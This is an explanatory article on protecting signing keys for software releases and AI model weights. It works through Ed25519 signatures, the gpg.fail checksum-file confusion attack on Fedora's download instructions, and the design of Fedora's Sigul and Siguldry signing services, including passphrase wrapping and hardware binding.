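# Protecting the keys that sign AI model weights and software releases

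## What does a signature on a model or software release prove?

A digital signature is a short string of bytes that a publisher supplies with a file so that recipients can check where the file came from and whether it changed on the way. Publishers of operating systems, phone apps and firmware routinely sign their releases. AI developers can sign model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, in the same way. A release artefact is any file that a developer publishes for others to run or load, such as a package, container image, app or checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights with its configuration and tokenizer files (the tokenizer cuts text into the units a model works on).

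Signatures matter largely because many users never download from the publisher's own machines. Fedora, a Linux distribution, spreads its releases through mirrors, which are servers run by other organisations. Milnes explains in *Cryptographic Signatures in Fedora* that users can still trust these downloads because Fedora distributes its keys by a separate route. That trust depends on one secret, the signing key, because anyone who steals it or gains the use of it can make a tampered file pass the signature check.

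### One small file, from publisher to user

To sign a file, the publisher first computes its digest, a short fingerprint, with a cryptographic hash function. The same bytes always give the same digest, a small change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same digest. For a file that contains only the letters "abc", the hash function SHA-256 gives 32 bytes that begin `ba7816bf`, according to test values from NIST, the US standards institute. SHA-512 gives 64 bytes that begin `ddaf35a1`, according to a test file from the open-source project Eclipse. Each function's digest is the same length for this three-byte file as for a checkpoint of several hundred gigabytes.

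Next comes the key pair, two numbers that a program generates together. The private half is the signing key, and the publisher keeps it secret. The public half goes to everyone. Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *EdDSA*, the document that specifies a widely used signature method, Ed25519, happen to include the SHA-512 digest of "abc" among their worked examples:

| Item | Length | First bytes | Who normally has it |
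| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digest of "abc" | 64 bytes | `ddaf35a1` | anyone with the file |
| Private half (signing key) | 32 bytes | `833fe624` | the publisher alone |
| Public half | 32 bytes | `ec172b93` | everyone |
| Signature | 64 bytes | `dc2a4459` | everyone |

The publisher uses the digest and the private half of the key pair to produce the signature. The user downloads the file and the signature, computes the digest from the downloaded file, and runs the verifying procedure on the digest, the signature and the public half of the key pair. The procedure returns yes or no.

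The arithmetic of Ed25519 lets a user check a signature without being able to make one. It uses a special rule to add points on a curve, starting from a fixed public point B. The private half of the key yields a secret number s, and the public half is the point A = sB. Computing A from s is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to get from A back to s with today's computers. To sign a message M, the publisher derives a one-off secret number r, computes R = rB, hashes R, A and M together into a number k, and computes S = r + ks (modulo a fixed large prime). The signature is the pair (R, S). The user recomputes k from public values and checks that SB = R + kA. (The standard's formula also multiplies both sides by a small constant.) The equation holds for a genuine signature because (r + ks)B = rB + k(sB). If one byte of M changes, k changes too and the equation fails. Fedora's release keys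 use an older method, RSA, but the publisher still signs with the private half and the user still checks with the public half.

A valid signature does not show who owns the key that made it. An attacker who can replace the file can generate a new key pair, sign the bad file, and present the new public key as the publisher's. The usual safeguard is a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. *Security Considerations for Code Signing* (Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues, 2018), a white paper from NIST and the US National Security Agency, describes the common form. The publisher sends its public key to a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for identities, and the authority confirms who the publisher is and signs the certificate. The user's machine can check the authority's signature because it already holds the authority's public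 key, or the key of another authority further up the chain. This preinstalled key is called a trust anchor, and it is only as trustworthy as the process that put it on the machine.

Fedora uses both a chain of this kind and a simpler method. When a PC starts with Secure Boot on, it uses a Microsoft key to verify a small first program. That program carries a Fedora certificate, which is then used to verify the boot loader and the kernel. Downloads don't rely on an outside authority. Fedora publishes its public keys and their fingerprints on its own website (the Fedora 43 key's fingerprint ends in `3164 5531`), and a careful user checks that the key matches its fingerprint. In effect, the user is trusting the website and the browser's connection to it when they download the key. OpenPGP, the signature format Fedora uses here, also calls such a published key a certificate, whether or not a third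 party has signed it.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that somebody used a particular signing key on these exact bytes. Publishers usually claim more. The Fedora Project's *Fedora Keeps You Safe* promises that a validly signed package came from Fedora and that nobody has altered it. That follows only if nobody but Fedora can get files signed with Fedora's key. The "abc" example shows what happens when this condition fails. Josefsson and Liusvaara printed its private key, as a test example must, so any reader can use it to sign any file, and the signature will be valid without identifying who made it.

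Even if the premise holds, the signature is not evidence that the file is safe. A publisher can sign a program with a serious bug, or a model trained to misbehave on a secret cue, and both signatures will verify. What a signature indicates about quality depends on the signer's policy. In the white paper's examples, an app store inspects programs before signing them with its own key, while an independent developer with a certificate signs whatever it chooses, without the operating-system vendor inspecting it.

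A signature also does not prove that the build was untampered. If an intruder alters the program on the build machine before signing, the altered version receives a valid signature from the publisher's key. The signature does not show that the right person requested it, because it identifies the key and not the employee or intruder who submitted the request. It also does not show that the file is current. An attacker can serve last year's release, with its known vulnerabilities and genuine signature, and the check will pass. Cooper and colleagues recommend putting the version number inside the signed data and having the user's machine refuse anything older than what it already runs.

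Signing protects the integrity of AI weights, meaning that users can detect changes, but it doesn't keep the weights secret. *Cleartext Signatures Considered Harmful* (2025), from the project behind GnuPG, the most common OpenPGP program, prints a signed message that anyone can read without special tools. Similarly, a thief who copies a checkpoint from a company's servers can load and run it whether or not it is signed. If the thief also takes the signature, it still verifies, and a buyer can use it to confirm that the weights are genuine. Signing requires only the signing key to be secret, while keeping the weights secret requires encryption and access control.

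### Key theft and key misuse

Cooper and colleagues say that signing keys need protection from "extraction or unauthorized use", and their list of threats treats the two separately. In key theft, an attacker obtains a copy of the signing key and can sign anywhere without being seen. In key misuse, an attacker gets the signing service to sign for them without obtaining the key. The signing service is the whole system that receives signing requests, checks them and returns signatures. A user who receives the resulting file cannot tell whether it came from key theft, key misuse or an honest release.

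A publisher has to respond differently to a thief who has copied the signing key than to one who can only use it through the publisher's network. A thief with a copy can make unlimited signatures offline on their own machine, without leaving entries in the publisher's logs. Removing the thief from the network doesn't stop this, so the publisher has to get every user's machine to stop trusting the key. That requires revocation, a published statement that the key is no longer good, and Cooper and colleagues warn that some systems have limited means of revocation.

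An attacker who misuses the signing service, by contrast, has to send it one request at a time. The service can record each request, refuse some, or hold them until a second person agrees, and the attacker can no longer sign files once their access ends. Misuse can still be serious, because one malicious update may be all an attacker wants, and files the service has already signed will still verify after the attacker loses access. Misuse may not require a break-in, since the white paper lists honest mistakes, weak procedures and insiders among the ways unauthorised code gets signed.

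Theft and misuse of a signing key require different defences. Keeping the key on a stripped-down, isolated machine, or in a hardware device built never to release it, helps prevent theft, but such a device will still sign a malicious file if the request is properly formed. Checking who is requesting a signature, requiring two approvals and reviewing the logs help prevent misuse, but they are useless once someone has a copy of the key. A publisher who has bought an expensive device to hold the key may therefore have addressed only the less likely threat. Any design for a signing service has to protect against both.

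### Checking the wrong bytes

All of this effort is wasted if users check one thing and run another. In December 2025, the security researchers Lexi Groves and Liam Wachter opened a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, by following Fedora's published instructions for verifying a download. Every check passed, but the machine then booted something other than Fedora. The demonstration did not require access to Fedora's signing key. *Responses to gpg.fail* (Brockmeier, 2026), an article on the Linux news site LWN, reports that the talk and its companion site, gpg.fail, listed 14 findings, 11 of which affected GnuPG.

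Fedora publishes and signs a small text file of digests (which it calls checksums) rather than signing its installation images directly. The file has a cleartext signature, which leaves the text readable and puts the signature in an encoded block underneath. The instructions told users to check the signature on the text file with `gpgv`, then run `sha256sum` to compute the downloaded image's digest and compare it with the one in the same file.

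*Thoughts on To Sign or Not to Sign* (Walfield, 2026) gives the clearest available account of how the attack worked. Walfield had a stake in the argument, since he is a developer of Sequoia, a rival to GnuPG that the talk also criticised. The attackers replaced the image and the text file together, as a malicious mirror could. They repacked Fedora's genuine signed text inside the encoded block, where `gpgv` found it and correctly reported a good signature. They put the digest of their own image in the readable part above the block. `sha256sum` does not check signatures, so it read this digest instead of the signed one, compared it with the malicious image, and correctly reported a match.

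Walfield adds that a simpler attack would also work: adding a line with a false digest outside the signed part of the file, though an attentive user might spot it. Doby Mick had already described this version on Fedora's own forum, in *Security and Usability Issues of Clear Signed Checksum Files*, using a checksum file from Fedora 40. One respondent saw no security issue because the verifying tool would ignore the added text. The tool that checks signatures does ignore it, but the one that checks digests does not. After a long exchange, the respondent conceded that detached signatures would be better.

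Fedora's correction joined the two steps by having the signature checker pass the text it has verified straight to `sha256sum`, which never opens the original file. *Fedora Verification Instructions* (neal, 2026), a reader comment under the LWN coverage, reports that the webmasters made the change within a couple of days and that neither program needed an update. Neither Walfield nor Brockmeier reported anyone using the trick on real downloads.

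People still disagree about where the fault lay. Groves and Wachter, in *OpenPGP Cleartext Signature Framework Susceptible to Format Confusion* (2025), put much of the blame on tools such as GnuPG, which by default do not show the user the text that the signature covers. Walfield answered that Sequoia's tool does show it and that the demonstration ignored the output, but he also admitted that a bug had let the tool accept another kind of signature when the user specified a cleartext one. The GnuPG project advises using detached signatures instead of cleartext ones for new work. A detached signature sits in a separate file and covers every byte of the original. Björn Persson, who called the old instructions "dangerously wrong" on Fedora's developer list, also recommended detached signatures. Signing the image itself this way leaves no second text to confuse with the first. This seems the better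 fix, since the corrected instructions are still safe only for people who follow them exactly.

Signing large files directly can be slow, though. *Replace clearsigned checksum files with detached signatures* (rombobeorn, 2026) asked Fedora to sign its images directly, and a maintainer worried that the current signing service would have to receive each whole image over the network. A test with a 4 GB file took 284 seconds, though heavy debug logging accounted for some of that. The request was still open in July 2026. Model checkpoints can be far larger, which is one reason to sign a manifest, a list of a release's files with the digest of each. The planned replacement for Fedora's service avoids the transfer by computing the digest on the requester's machine and sending only that. The service then signs a 32- or 64-byte digest without receiving the file, so it can't check that the digest came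 from the file the requester claims.

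## How can a signing service stay off the open network?

If the machine that holds a project's signing key runs an ordinary network service, anyone who can reach that service can look for a bug in it. Keeping the machine off the network avoids this, but then somebody has to carry each file to it and carry the signature back, which is awkward for a project that signs files every day. In 2008 Fedora chose a compromise that it still uses. Its signing service, Sigul, keeps the keys on a machine that receives requests over the network but accepts no incoming connections.

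In *RFC* (October 2008), Miloslav Trmač asked Fedora's developers to review the design for a server that would store signing keys without giving direct access to everyone entitled to sign with them. If signers don't need their own copies of a key, there are fewer copies to steal.

### Three machines

Trmač's design, which he set out on Fedora's wiki, divides the work among three computers. The signer uses the client to request a signature. The signing server holds the keys and makes the signatures. The bridge faces the network but holds no signing key. It authenticates clients and passes their requests to the server.

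The bridge exists because much of the work around signing needs a network but not a key. Fedora builds its software into RPM packages on a system called Koji. The bridge can fetch a package from Koji and return the signature, so the signing server needs no access to Koji or to the package repositories. The bridge also checks that requests have the correct form, logs them, and serves clients in turn so that one can't crowd out the rest.

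Trmač also limited what clients could request. Sigul makes complete signatures in particular formats, such as a signed package, but doesn't let clients apply a key directly to any number they supply. He left that operation out to avoid chosen-plaintext attacks, in which an attacker picks the inputs to a key and exploits the results.

### A server that only dials out

A program that accepts network connections listens on a port, a numbered address on its machine. Any computer that can reach the port can send it data, and the program has to process some of that data before it can identify the sender. A bug in that early processing can let in an attacker who has no password or certificate.

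The signing server opens a connection to the bridge and waits for work, instead of listening on a port. The bridge sends requests back over that connection. A firewall can therefore refuse every incoming connection to the server, and in Trmač's design it also blocks the server's other network access.

In Sigul's *Signing server setup*, the administrator starts the bridge first, and it logs "Waiting for the server to connect". The signing server starts next, connects to the bridge, and logs that it is waiting for a request. The bridge starts waiting for a client only after the server has connected.

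The following July, Keating (2009) planned Fedora's installation in *Proposed setup for sigul bridge/server for review* and noted the same advantage. Because the server starts the connection, only the bridge has to listen for connections. Keating also considered requiring clients to connect through an encrypted tunnel on another Fedora machine, which would have kept even the bridge off the open internet.

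The bridge and server communicate over mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which each side proves its identity with a certificate. Trmač specified that each side should accept only one certificate. An attacker who diverts the server's traffic to another machine can therefore interrupt signing but can't pose as the bridge.

Refusing incoming connections makes the server harder to run, because administrators can't log in over the network. Fedora's maintenance procedure, *sigul upgrade*, tells them to use a serial or management console instead. They first agree on a quiet time with the release engineers. After a restart, somebody has to log in at the console, start the signing program and type a password. Fedora has two signing servers so that one can work while staff update the other, but staff have to copy any change to the key database between them by hand. The console is also a way into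 the machine, so closing every port adds little security if the console is poorly protected.

Trmač considered connecting the two machines with a USB or serial cable instead of a network. He decided against it because a network connection already splits data into packets, detects errors, resends lost data and comes with debugging tools, all of which he would have had to write again for a cable. He left the option open for later. A cable would have removed the server's networking software as a target, but the signing program would still have had to process the same requests from outside.

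### Two layers of encryption

TLS protects data only between the two ends of a connection. With one TLS connection from client to bridge and another from bridge to server, the bridge would decrypt everything that passed through it. Anyone who controlled the bridge could read the secrets that unlock the keys, or replace the file a signer wanted signed. Hiding everything from the bridge wouldn't have worked either, because the bridge has to read a request to determine which package to fetch.

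Trmač therefore split the traffic into two streams. The bridge can read the outer stream, which carries the parts of the request it needs. The inner stream contains a second TLS session, nested inside the first, that runs from the client to the signing server. The bridge relays this session but doesn't have the keys to decrypt it. The client checks the signing server's certificate while setting up the inner session, so the bridge can't impersonate the server.

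The inner session carries passwords and passphrases, and it authenticates the whole request, including the parts in the outer stream. The bridge can read which package a client wants signed, but if it changes the request or inserts other data, the server's check fails. To defeat this check, an attacker on the bridge would have to break the inner session or the hash function that authenticates the request.

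An early version of the design used a modified form of TLS. Trmač later replaced it with an ordinary TLS session inside another. This seems safer, since few people would have reviewed a private variant of the protocol.

### One package from request to signature

The setup instructions use a small package, `basesystem-8.1-1`, as an example. Signing it takes these steps:

1. The signing server has already connected to the bridge and is waiting.
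2. The signer runs a command that names a key and the package. The client connects to the bridge, and the two exchange certificates. The bridge checks that the client's certificate is valid and that its owner belongs to the group of people allowed to use the service. It doesn't accept a password instead, so an outsider who has only learned somebody's password gets no further.
3. The client sends the outer part of the request. The bridge logs it and checks its form.
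4. If the client asked for a package from Koji, the bridge fetches it and adds it to the request. Otherwise the client supplies the file. The bridge has its own Koji account, which acts on behalf of the signer's account.
5. Through the inner session, the client sends the signer's passphrase for that key, along with the data that authenticates the request.
6. The signing server checks the request, unlocks the key and makes the signature. It logs what it did and sends a copy of the log to another computer.
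7. The server sends back the signature. The bridge passes it to the client or, if the client asked for this, stores it in Koji.
8. The server disconnects and starts a new process, which connects to the bridge and waits for the next request.

Step 4 leaves a gap because a signer can have a package signed without downloading it. To narrow the gap, the signing request includes a checksum of the package or of its header (the part that describes the contents), which the server can check against the package it received. This only helps if the signer got the checksum from a reliable source. If the checksum came from the same altered package, it will match and the server won't detect the change.

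The last step, ending the signing process after each request, limits how long an attack can last. It clears the unlocked key and anything a malicious request left in memory, and it ensures that one signer's request never runs in a process that has already handled another's. It wouldn't remove an intruder who had escaped from the signing program into the operating system.

A certification authority issues the certificates in step 2, and anybody with its private key can make a certificate in an authorised signer's name. The quick setup in Sigul's instructions copies that key onto the signing server and, by reusing the same commands, onto the client. The instructions warn at the start that it is safer to create the certificates elsewhere and give the machines only the authority's public certificate. An organisation building a similar service should follow that advice, because a key that can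 create new signers should not be kept on an ordinary signer's laptop.

Fedora's signing routine has changed since 2008. Milnes describes a program called Robosignatory that waits for builds to finish, downloads the results, has Sigul sign them and uploads the signed files. A small group of trusted operators can also send requests. Requests still go through the bridge to the signing servers, but the bridge has less need to fetch packages because Robosignatory moves the files.

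### Isolated but still online

Sigul's signing server is isolated but not offline. It stays connected to the bridge whenever it is working, and the bridge is connected to the rest of the network. A program on the machine that holds the keys handles every request the bridge accepts. If that program has a bug, an attacker who has a valid client certificate or has taken over the bridge may be able to exploit it remotely. The copy of the log also needs some route off the machine.

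A key is much less exposed on a machine that is never connected to a network. Certification authorities often keep their root keys offline in this way. A root key is rarely used, and its purpose is to certify which other keys should be trusted. Fastly's *How we built a better TLS certification authority* describes how the company set up its own authority. For the root key ceremony, staff used a laptop that ran read-only software and had all its radio hardware removed. They followed a written script, and much of the typing was automated to prevent mistakes. No one could be alone in the sensitive areas of the site.

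| Machine that holds the key | How a request arrives | What a distant attacker can try | What each signature costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary server | Over connections that other machines open | Bugs in any program that listens, and stolen logins | Little |
| Sigul's signing server | Over the connection that it opened to the bridge | Malicious requests sent through the bridge | Little, though maintenance needs a console |
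| Machine that is never connected | By hand, for example on a USB stick | Nothing directly, but a file on the stick may be malicious | People's time, and usually a journey |

A ceremony is reasonable for a key that signs a few times a year. Fedora signs packages whenever builds finish, so a ceremony would require staff beside the machine all day, and they would probably start approving files without looking at them. For a key in constant use, the outbound-only design seems the better compromise, as long as nobody treats it as offline.

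### Why Fedora is replacing Sigul

Sigul's code has aged worse than its design because it depends on python-nss, a library that lets Python programs use the cryptographic code behind Sigul's certificates and encrypted connections. *The future of artifact signing in Fedora*, a discussion on the project's forum, began because nobody maintains python-nss any longer and Fedora 42 doesn't include it. The signing server runs on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, an older system that still has the library, so the problem was not yet urgent. But it is risky to leave python-nss without a maintainer when it handles data from the network on the machine Fedora most wants to protect. If somebody finds a flaw in it, Fedora may have to write the fix itself.

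The developer who opened the discussion had recently written a new Sigul client and offered to rewrite the bridge and the server. The participants also looked at what already existed:

- **HashiCorp Vault**, a commercial product for storing secrets. Red Hat staff were working on a way to manage signing requests with it, which might have suited Konflux, a build system that Fedora was thinking of adopting. Vault's licence isn't open source, and one participant wanted to avoid depending on such a product.
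- **Sigstore**, an open-source signing project. The developer thought it useful for checking who had published a piece of outside software, but not for signing Fedora's own files. That judgement came from reading the documentation, and the developer said it might be mistaken.
- **Other distributions' tools.** Debian's seemed too closely tied to Debian. The developer hoped to learn more about openSUSE's from somebody who knew them.

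These objections are mostly about licences and fit, and they don't show that a rewritten Sigul would be more secure than Vault. A rewrite also needs somebody to maintain it indefinitely, and the developer acknowledged that they won't always be around to do it.

### How Siguldry changes the design

The rewrite is Siguldry. It keeps the three machines, mutual TLS and the outbound connection, but it changes what passes between them.

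According to Siguldry's documentation, the client sends the bridge a short header, and everything after that goes through the inner session. Sigul let traffic for the bridge mix with inner-session traffic. Siguldry's bridge checks certificates and then relays data it can't read, so it is simpler and an intruder there learns less. But it can't check the form of a request or fetch a package, and it can record who connected but not what they asked for. In Trmač's design, the bridge's checks on requests helped protect the signing server. Siguldry's server has to handle malformed requests itself, although only clients with valid certificates can send them.

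Clients now send only a file's digest, so requests are much smaller and the server no longer needs to handle large files that might contain something malicious. Fedora's *Releases* (2026) dates this change to version 0.5.0, published on 12 March 2026. That version also moved key unlocking out of the main server program and into a separate process for each client connection, which extends Sigul's practice of using a new process for each request.

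The same release removed the server's command for making OpenPGP signatures, so client software now has to put the signature into its final format. This brings Siguldry closer to the bare operation that Trmač had excluded. A server that accepts only digests still gives an attacker less freedom than one that accepts any number, but it can't distinguish a package's digest from a boot loader's. Fedora would have to control what gets signed in other ways, such as keeping a separate key for each purpose and limiting who may use each one.

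Clients reach the new service mainly through a PKCS#11 module. PKCS#11 is the standard programming interface for hardware key stores, which are devices built never to release their keys. Many signing tools already support it. Fedora's *Siguldry*, the project's introduction to the software, lists OpenSSL, Sequoia and several programs that sign boot files. These tools request a signature from the module as if a device were plugged into the computer, and the remote server returns the signature. Clients have no command for extracting a key.

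The module reaches the bridge through a small proxy program, which handles the network connection. The module talks to the proxy over a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. A build can therefore run with no network access and still get its output signed, as long as the administrator makes the socket available inside it. However, any program in the build that can reach the socket may be able to request signatures. A tester trying the packages described in jcline's notice of the Siguldry 0.6.0 update (2026) found that, with no proxy running, the module failed to start and printed errors during installation. The developer replied that this was expected, though not ideal, and opened two tickets to improve it.

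A standard interface also makes it easier to sign new kinds of files. Fedora doesn't sign most of its container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. *Container Signing Initial Proposal* (thebeanogamer, 2026) explains that nobody added container signing to Sigul, and that the PKCS#11 module would make it much simpler. In the replies, a contributor from CoreOS, one of Fedora's editions, argued that Fedora should eventually build all its containers in Konflux, and that somebody would need to work out how to connect Konflux to Siguldry. So Fedora may end up using the two together. *Artifact Signing in Fedora* (Flock to Fedora, 2026), a conference talk summary from that June, also promises signatures designed to withstand quantum computers.

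None of this protects Fedora's releases yet. Milnes's page on Fedora's signing, still unchanged in late August 2026, lists Siguldry as not deployed. Milnes based the text largely on reading source code, and the first draft said Siguldry signed Fedora's boot files. A reviewer who knew the software corrected this. The review in Milnes (2026), in *Cryptographic Signatures Documentation*, shows that Fedora was using only one small program from the same code collection, and that program sends its requests to the old Sigul server.

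Siguldry's developers still call it experimental and expect to make more incompatible changes before version 1.0. Fedora's package index (2026) listed version 0.7.2 by June. Siguldry can already import keys and users from a Sigul database, but Fedora hasn't yet switched from Sigul, which thebeanogamer describes as a much bigger job than signing containers.

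## How can people authorise signatures without holding the key?

Before Fedora had a signing service, it gave everyone who was allowed to sign the passphrase that unlocked the signing key. The Fedora Project's *Fedora Signing Server Spec*, an early plan for the service, explains that this made it extremely difficult to revoke someone's permission to sign. A former signer would still know the passphrase, and changing it would not help if they had kept a copy of the old key file. The plan therefore called for a server that would let people sign without knowing the passphrase.

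### Encrypting the key twice

When Sigul's signing server creates a signing key, it also generates a long random key passphrase and stores the key encrypted under it. The server keeps no readable copy of the key passphrase. For each person with access to the key, it stores a copy of the key passphrase encrypted under that person's own user passphrase. Encrypting one secret under another is called wrapping.

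To sign a file, a signer, Alice, sends her passphrase to the server through the encrypted session that the bridge can't read. The server uses the passphrase to recover a secret, P, uses P to recover the signing key, K, and makes the signature. Alice gets the signature back but never sees P or K.

To let Bob sign as well, the server needs a copy of P that Bob's passphrase will open. It can only make one while it has P in readable form, so somebody who already has access has to take part. Alice sends `uA` again, the server recovers P, and it wraps P a second time under `uB`. To remove Bob, the server deletes his copy. The database changes like this:

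| Event | What the server stores for this key afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| The server creates the key for Alice | `E(P, K)`, `E(uA, P)` |
| Alice signs a file | no change |
| Alice enrols Bob | `E(P, K)`, `E(uA, P)`, `E(uB, P)` |
| An administrator removes Bob | `E(P, K)`, `E(uA, P)` |

K and its public half stay the same when a signer joins or leaves, so people who download Fedora don't have to do anything.

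When Alice enrols Bob, she sets his first passphrase, so she knows it until he replaces it with Sigul's `change-passphrase` command. If he never does, a log entry in his name is poor evidence that Bob made the request.

Kryoptic, a program that stores keys behind the PKCS#11 interface, follows the same pattern. It accepts two PINs, one for the user and one for recovery. According to Docs.rs' *kryoptic-lib 1.5.0*, it turns each PIN into an encryption key with a standard function, PBKDF2, and either PIN unlocks the same storage key.

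Wrapping protects only the copies of K that the server makes. Sigul can also import an existing key from a file, and whoever exported that file had the whole key. A publisher that moves an old key into a signing service has to find and destroy the earlier copies or replace the key.

### Who may do what

The client's manual, manpath.be's *sigul(1)*, groups its commands by who may run them:

| Role | Secret that proves it | What it allows | What it doesn't allow |
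| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Server administrator | A personal password | Add and delete users, create and delete keys, remove a user's access to a key | Sign with an existing key, or give anyone access to it |
| Key administrator | Their own user passphrase for that key | Sign, and grant or remove access to that key | Add new people to the server |
| Signer | Their own user passphrase for that key | Sign, and change that passphrase | Grant access to others |

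One person can have several roles, and a signer has a separate passphrase for each key. Early in the design, Trmač separated the administrator's password from these passphrases, so the password used to manage accounts doesn't unlock any key.

A server administrator who has no passphrase for a key can't create a signer for it, because the server can't make a wrapped copy of P without first unlocking P. This protection doesn't depend on the server program checking permissions, so an administrator who added a user by editing the database by hand would still have no copy of P to put there. Administrators can still delete keys and remove signers, so a hostile one could stop Fedora from signing.

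The separation between a key administrator and an ordinary signer is weaker. Bob's passphrase unlocks the same P as Alice's, and only a rule in the server program stops him from enrolling a third person. A server administrator can remove this restriction with one command that makes Bob a key administrator. So a server administrator and any signer can together enrol anyone they like.

This combination also has a legitimate use, restoring access after a forgotten passphrase. If Alice forgets hers, nobody can reset it directly, because the server would need P to make her a new copy. But a server administrator can promote Bob, who then removes Alice and enrols her again. If Alice was the only user, the key is lost. For the same reason, the client won't remove the last user of a key and requires the administrator to delete the key instead. A publisher should give at least two people access to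 every key it must not lose.

Besides removing Bob from the database, an administrator can shut him out by removing him from the group whose membership the bridge checks. This group is called "signers" in settings published by the Fedora Project. Removing him from the group cuts off his access to every key at once, which is useful in an emergency.

Strict control over keys can also make automation harder. In a mailing-list thread that Gompa (2019) began about Sigul's future, Miroslav Suchý explained why he hadn't used it for Copr, a Fedora service that builds packages for outside contributors. Sigul's procedure for creating a new key was very strict, and Copr needed to automate that step. He chose obs-signd instead, which he considered secure enough.

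### Old backups and weak passphrases

In the 2008 design, P never changes. Suppose someone backs up the server on Monday and an administrator removes Bob on Tuesday. Monday's backup still contains `E(uB, P)` and `E(P, K)`. If Bob gets hold of it, he can use his old passphrase to recover P and then K on his own computer. Removing him prevents key misuse through the service but not key theft.

Choosing a new P whenever somebody leaves protects only newer copies of the database, and only against someone who had learned P itself. Monday's backup still contains everything needed to unlock K, and users still trust K, so the publisher would have to destroy the backup or replace K. Similarly, if Alice changes her passphrase because she thinks somebody saw it, the old one still works on old copies of the database.

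Fedora keeps its key database on two signing servers, and staff copy changes between them by hand. If Bob's entry is removed from the first server, it stays on the second until somebody copies the change across. Backups could create further copies. Fedora's design page leaves open whether Sigul needs its own backup facility or whether administrators will back up the complete system. A complete backup would put a copy of the key database wherever the backups are stored.

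Milnes notes that Fedora reduces the damage by generating a new key pair for each release. A backup made before a release key existed can't reveal that key, but it can reveal the keys for older releases that people still use.

A thief who has no passphrase can try to guess one. Guessing P itself is infeasible. Server settings from the Fedora Project make newly generated key passphrases 64 characters long, which would allow 2^256 possibilities even if each character had only 16 possible values. User passphrases are easier to guess because people choose them, and the thief can test guesses against any wrapped copy of P. The thief tries a guess on `E(uB, P)`, uses the result on `E(P, K)`, and checks whether a working key comes out. On the thief's own computers, nothing limits or records the attempts.

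The risk grows with the number of signers, because a thief needs to guess only one passphrase. Suppose a key has 10 signers and the thief has a 1% chance of guessing each passphrase, independently of the others. The chance of guessing none of them is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the chance of guessing at least one is about 9.6%. With 20 signers, it is about 18%.

One careless person can add more risk than ten new signers. If nine of the 10 passphrases each have a 1% chance of being compromised and the last has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 27%. Strengthening the other nine can't bring it below 20%.

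### Binding the secrets to hardware

Both weaknesses arise because a copy of the database works as well on a thief's computer as on the signing server. Hardware binding changes this by adding a layer of encryption that only a particular device can remove. Let H be a key held in a hardware key store attached to the signing server. Instead of `E(uA, P)`, the server stores `E(H, E(uA, P))`. To sign for Alice, the server has the device remove the outer layer, then uses her passphrase to decrypt the inner one.

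Bob can no longer use his old passphrase to open a stolen backup, because he can't remove the outer layer without the device. A thief can't test guesses at a passphrase for the same reason, so even a weak passphrase is safe from someone who has only a copy of the files.

Patrick Uiterwijk, who maintained Sigul in 2019, wrote in the thread that Gompa began that Sigul could bind keys to hardware on the client, the server or both. In *Document how secret binding works*, ertzing reported finding no explanation of this feature outside the code, and asked what the client and server bindings did and whether they had to match. Nobody provided an explanation, but ertzing had got a trial installation working with a binding method called "test" and the passphrase written in a file, and admitted that this was "clearly not ideal". An administrator who copied that set-up might wrongly think that the stored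 secrets were tied to a device.

Milnes says that Fedora's own installation of Sigul protects the keys in its database with a password and PKCS#11 devices, currently YubiKeys, which are small USB security devices. When a request arrives, one device decrypts the key material and a separate device makes the signature. Milnes doesn't explain how the second device gets the key that the first decrypted, so Fedora's release keys may pass through the server's memory.

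In many systems that bind stored keys to hardware, the keys still pass through the computer's memory. PGXN's *KMS* describes this limit in a database encryption extension. A hardware device holds one master key, which wraps the keys that encrypt the data, so a thief with the disk gets only wrapped keys. But the database server does the encryption itself, so the unwrapped keys must pass through its memory, which it wipes after use. Binding therefore protects a copied disk, but a program that has taken over the running server can still wait for a key to be unlocked and read it from memory. Generating and using a key entirely inside the device is more secure but has its own drawbacks.

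Binding also makes it harder to recover from a disaster. If the device breaks, the publisher can't use the backups. Signotaur, a commercial signing server, ties its master key to one Windows machine. FinalBuilder's *At-Rest Secret Encryption*, part of the Signotaur manual, warns that copying the files to a new server won't work. The administrator has to create an archive containing the master key, encrypted with a passphrase, and restore it on the new machine. This is sensible, but anyone who obtains the archive can again try to guess the passphrase. The passphrase should therefore be long and random, and the archive should be kept somewhere safer than ordinary backups. A publisher with a second device that can remove the same outer layer doesn't need such an archive.

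Copies made before a publisher turns on binding have no outer layer, so they remain vulnerable to both attacks until somebody destroys them or the publisher replaces the keys.

It isn't clear how much of this Siguldry will keep. In their overview, Siguldry's developers make the server responsible for keeping signing keys safe, but they don't specify which stored secrets it binds to hardware. Siguldry can import a Sigul database, so Fedora would need to settle this before moving. If the import decrypted bound secrets and stored them without binding them again, both weaknesses would return.

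### When no person is there to type the passphrase

So far Alice has typed her passphrase whenever she wanted a signature. People still sometimes sign Fedora's files by hand. In one ticket, Red Hat asks for signatures on version 0.26.0 of Butane, a configuration tool, before its programs go onto GitHub. The ticket includes a script that runs Sigul with the Fedora 43 key, and Red Hat calls this "a manual process for now".

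Most signing is automatic. Robosignatory, the program that has Sigul sign Fedora's finished builds, has several parts that respond to different events, according to the Fedora Project's *python3-robosignatory*. When a build receives a particular tag in Koji, one part has it signed and moves it to another tag. A second signs new versions of Fedora's ready-made system images, and a third fetches CoreOS files from Amazon's storage and uploads the signatures there.

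Robosignatory needs a user passphrase like any other signer, but nobody is present to enter it, so the passphrase has to be on a machine. Sigul's `--batch` option allows this by reading passphrases from a program's input instead of a keyboard. The example in Pagure's *sigul* writes the passphrase directly into the command. A script written that way would reveal the passphrase to anyone who could read the script, including a copy in a backup or code repository.

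Anyone who takes over Robosignatory's machine can request signatures without knowing or guessing anything. If a tag in Koji triggers a signature, anyone who can apply that tag can in effect authorise the signature, even if they have never had a Sigul account. Fedora therefore has to guard the right to tag builds as carefully as the right to sign them.

Per-user authorisation is still useful here. Robosignatory has its own account, `autopen`, which an administrator can remove without disturbing the human signers or changing K. The account can use only the keys someone has granted it, and Sigul won't let it enrol anyone else unless it is a key administrator. Uiterwijk also said that Sigul logs exactly what was signed and by whom, which would let investigators separate the machine's requests from those of people. Someone who steals a machine's passphrase can use the key but doesn't get a copy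 of it.

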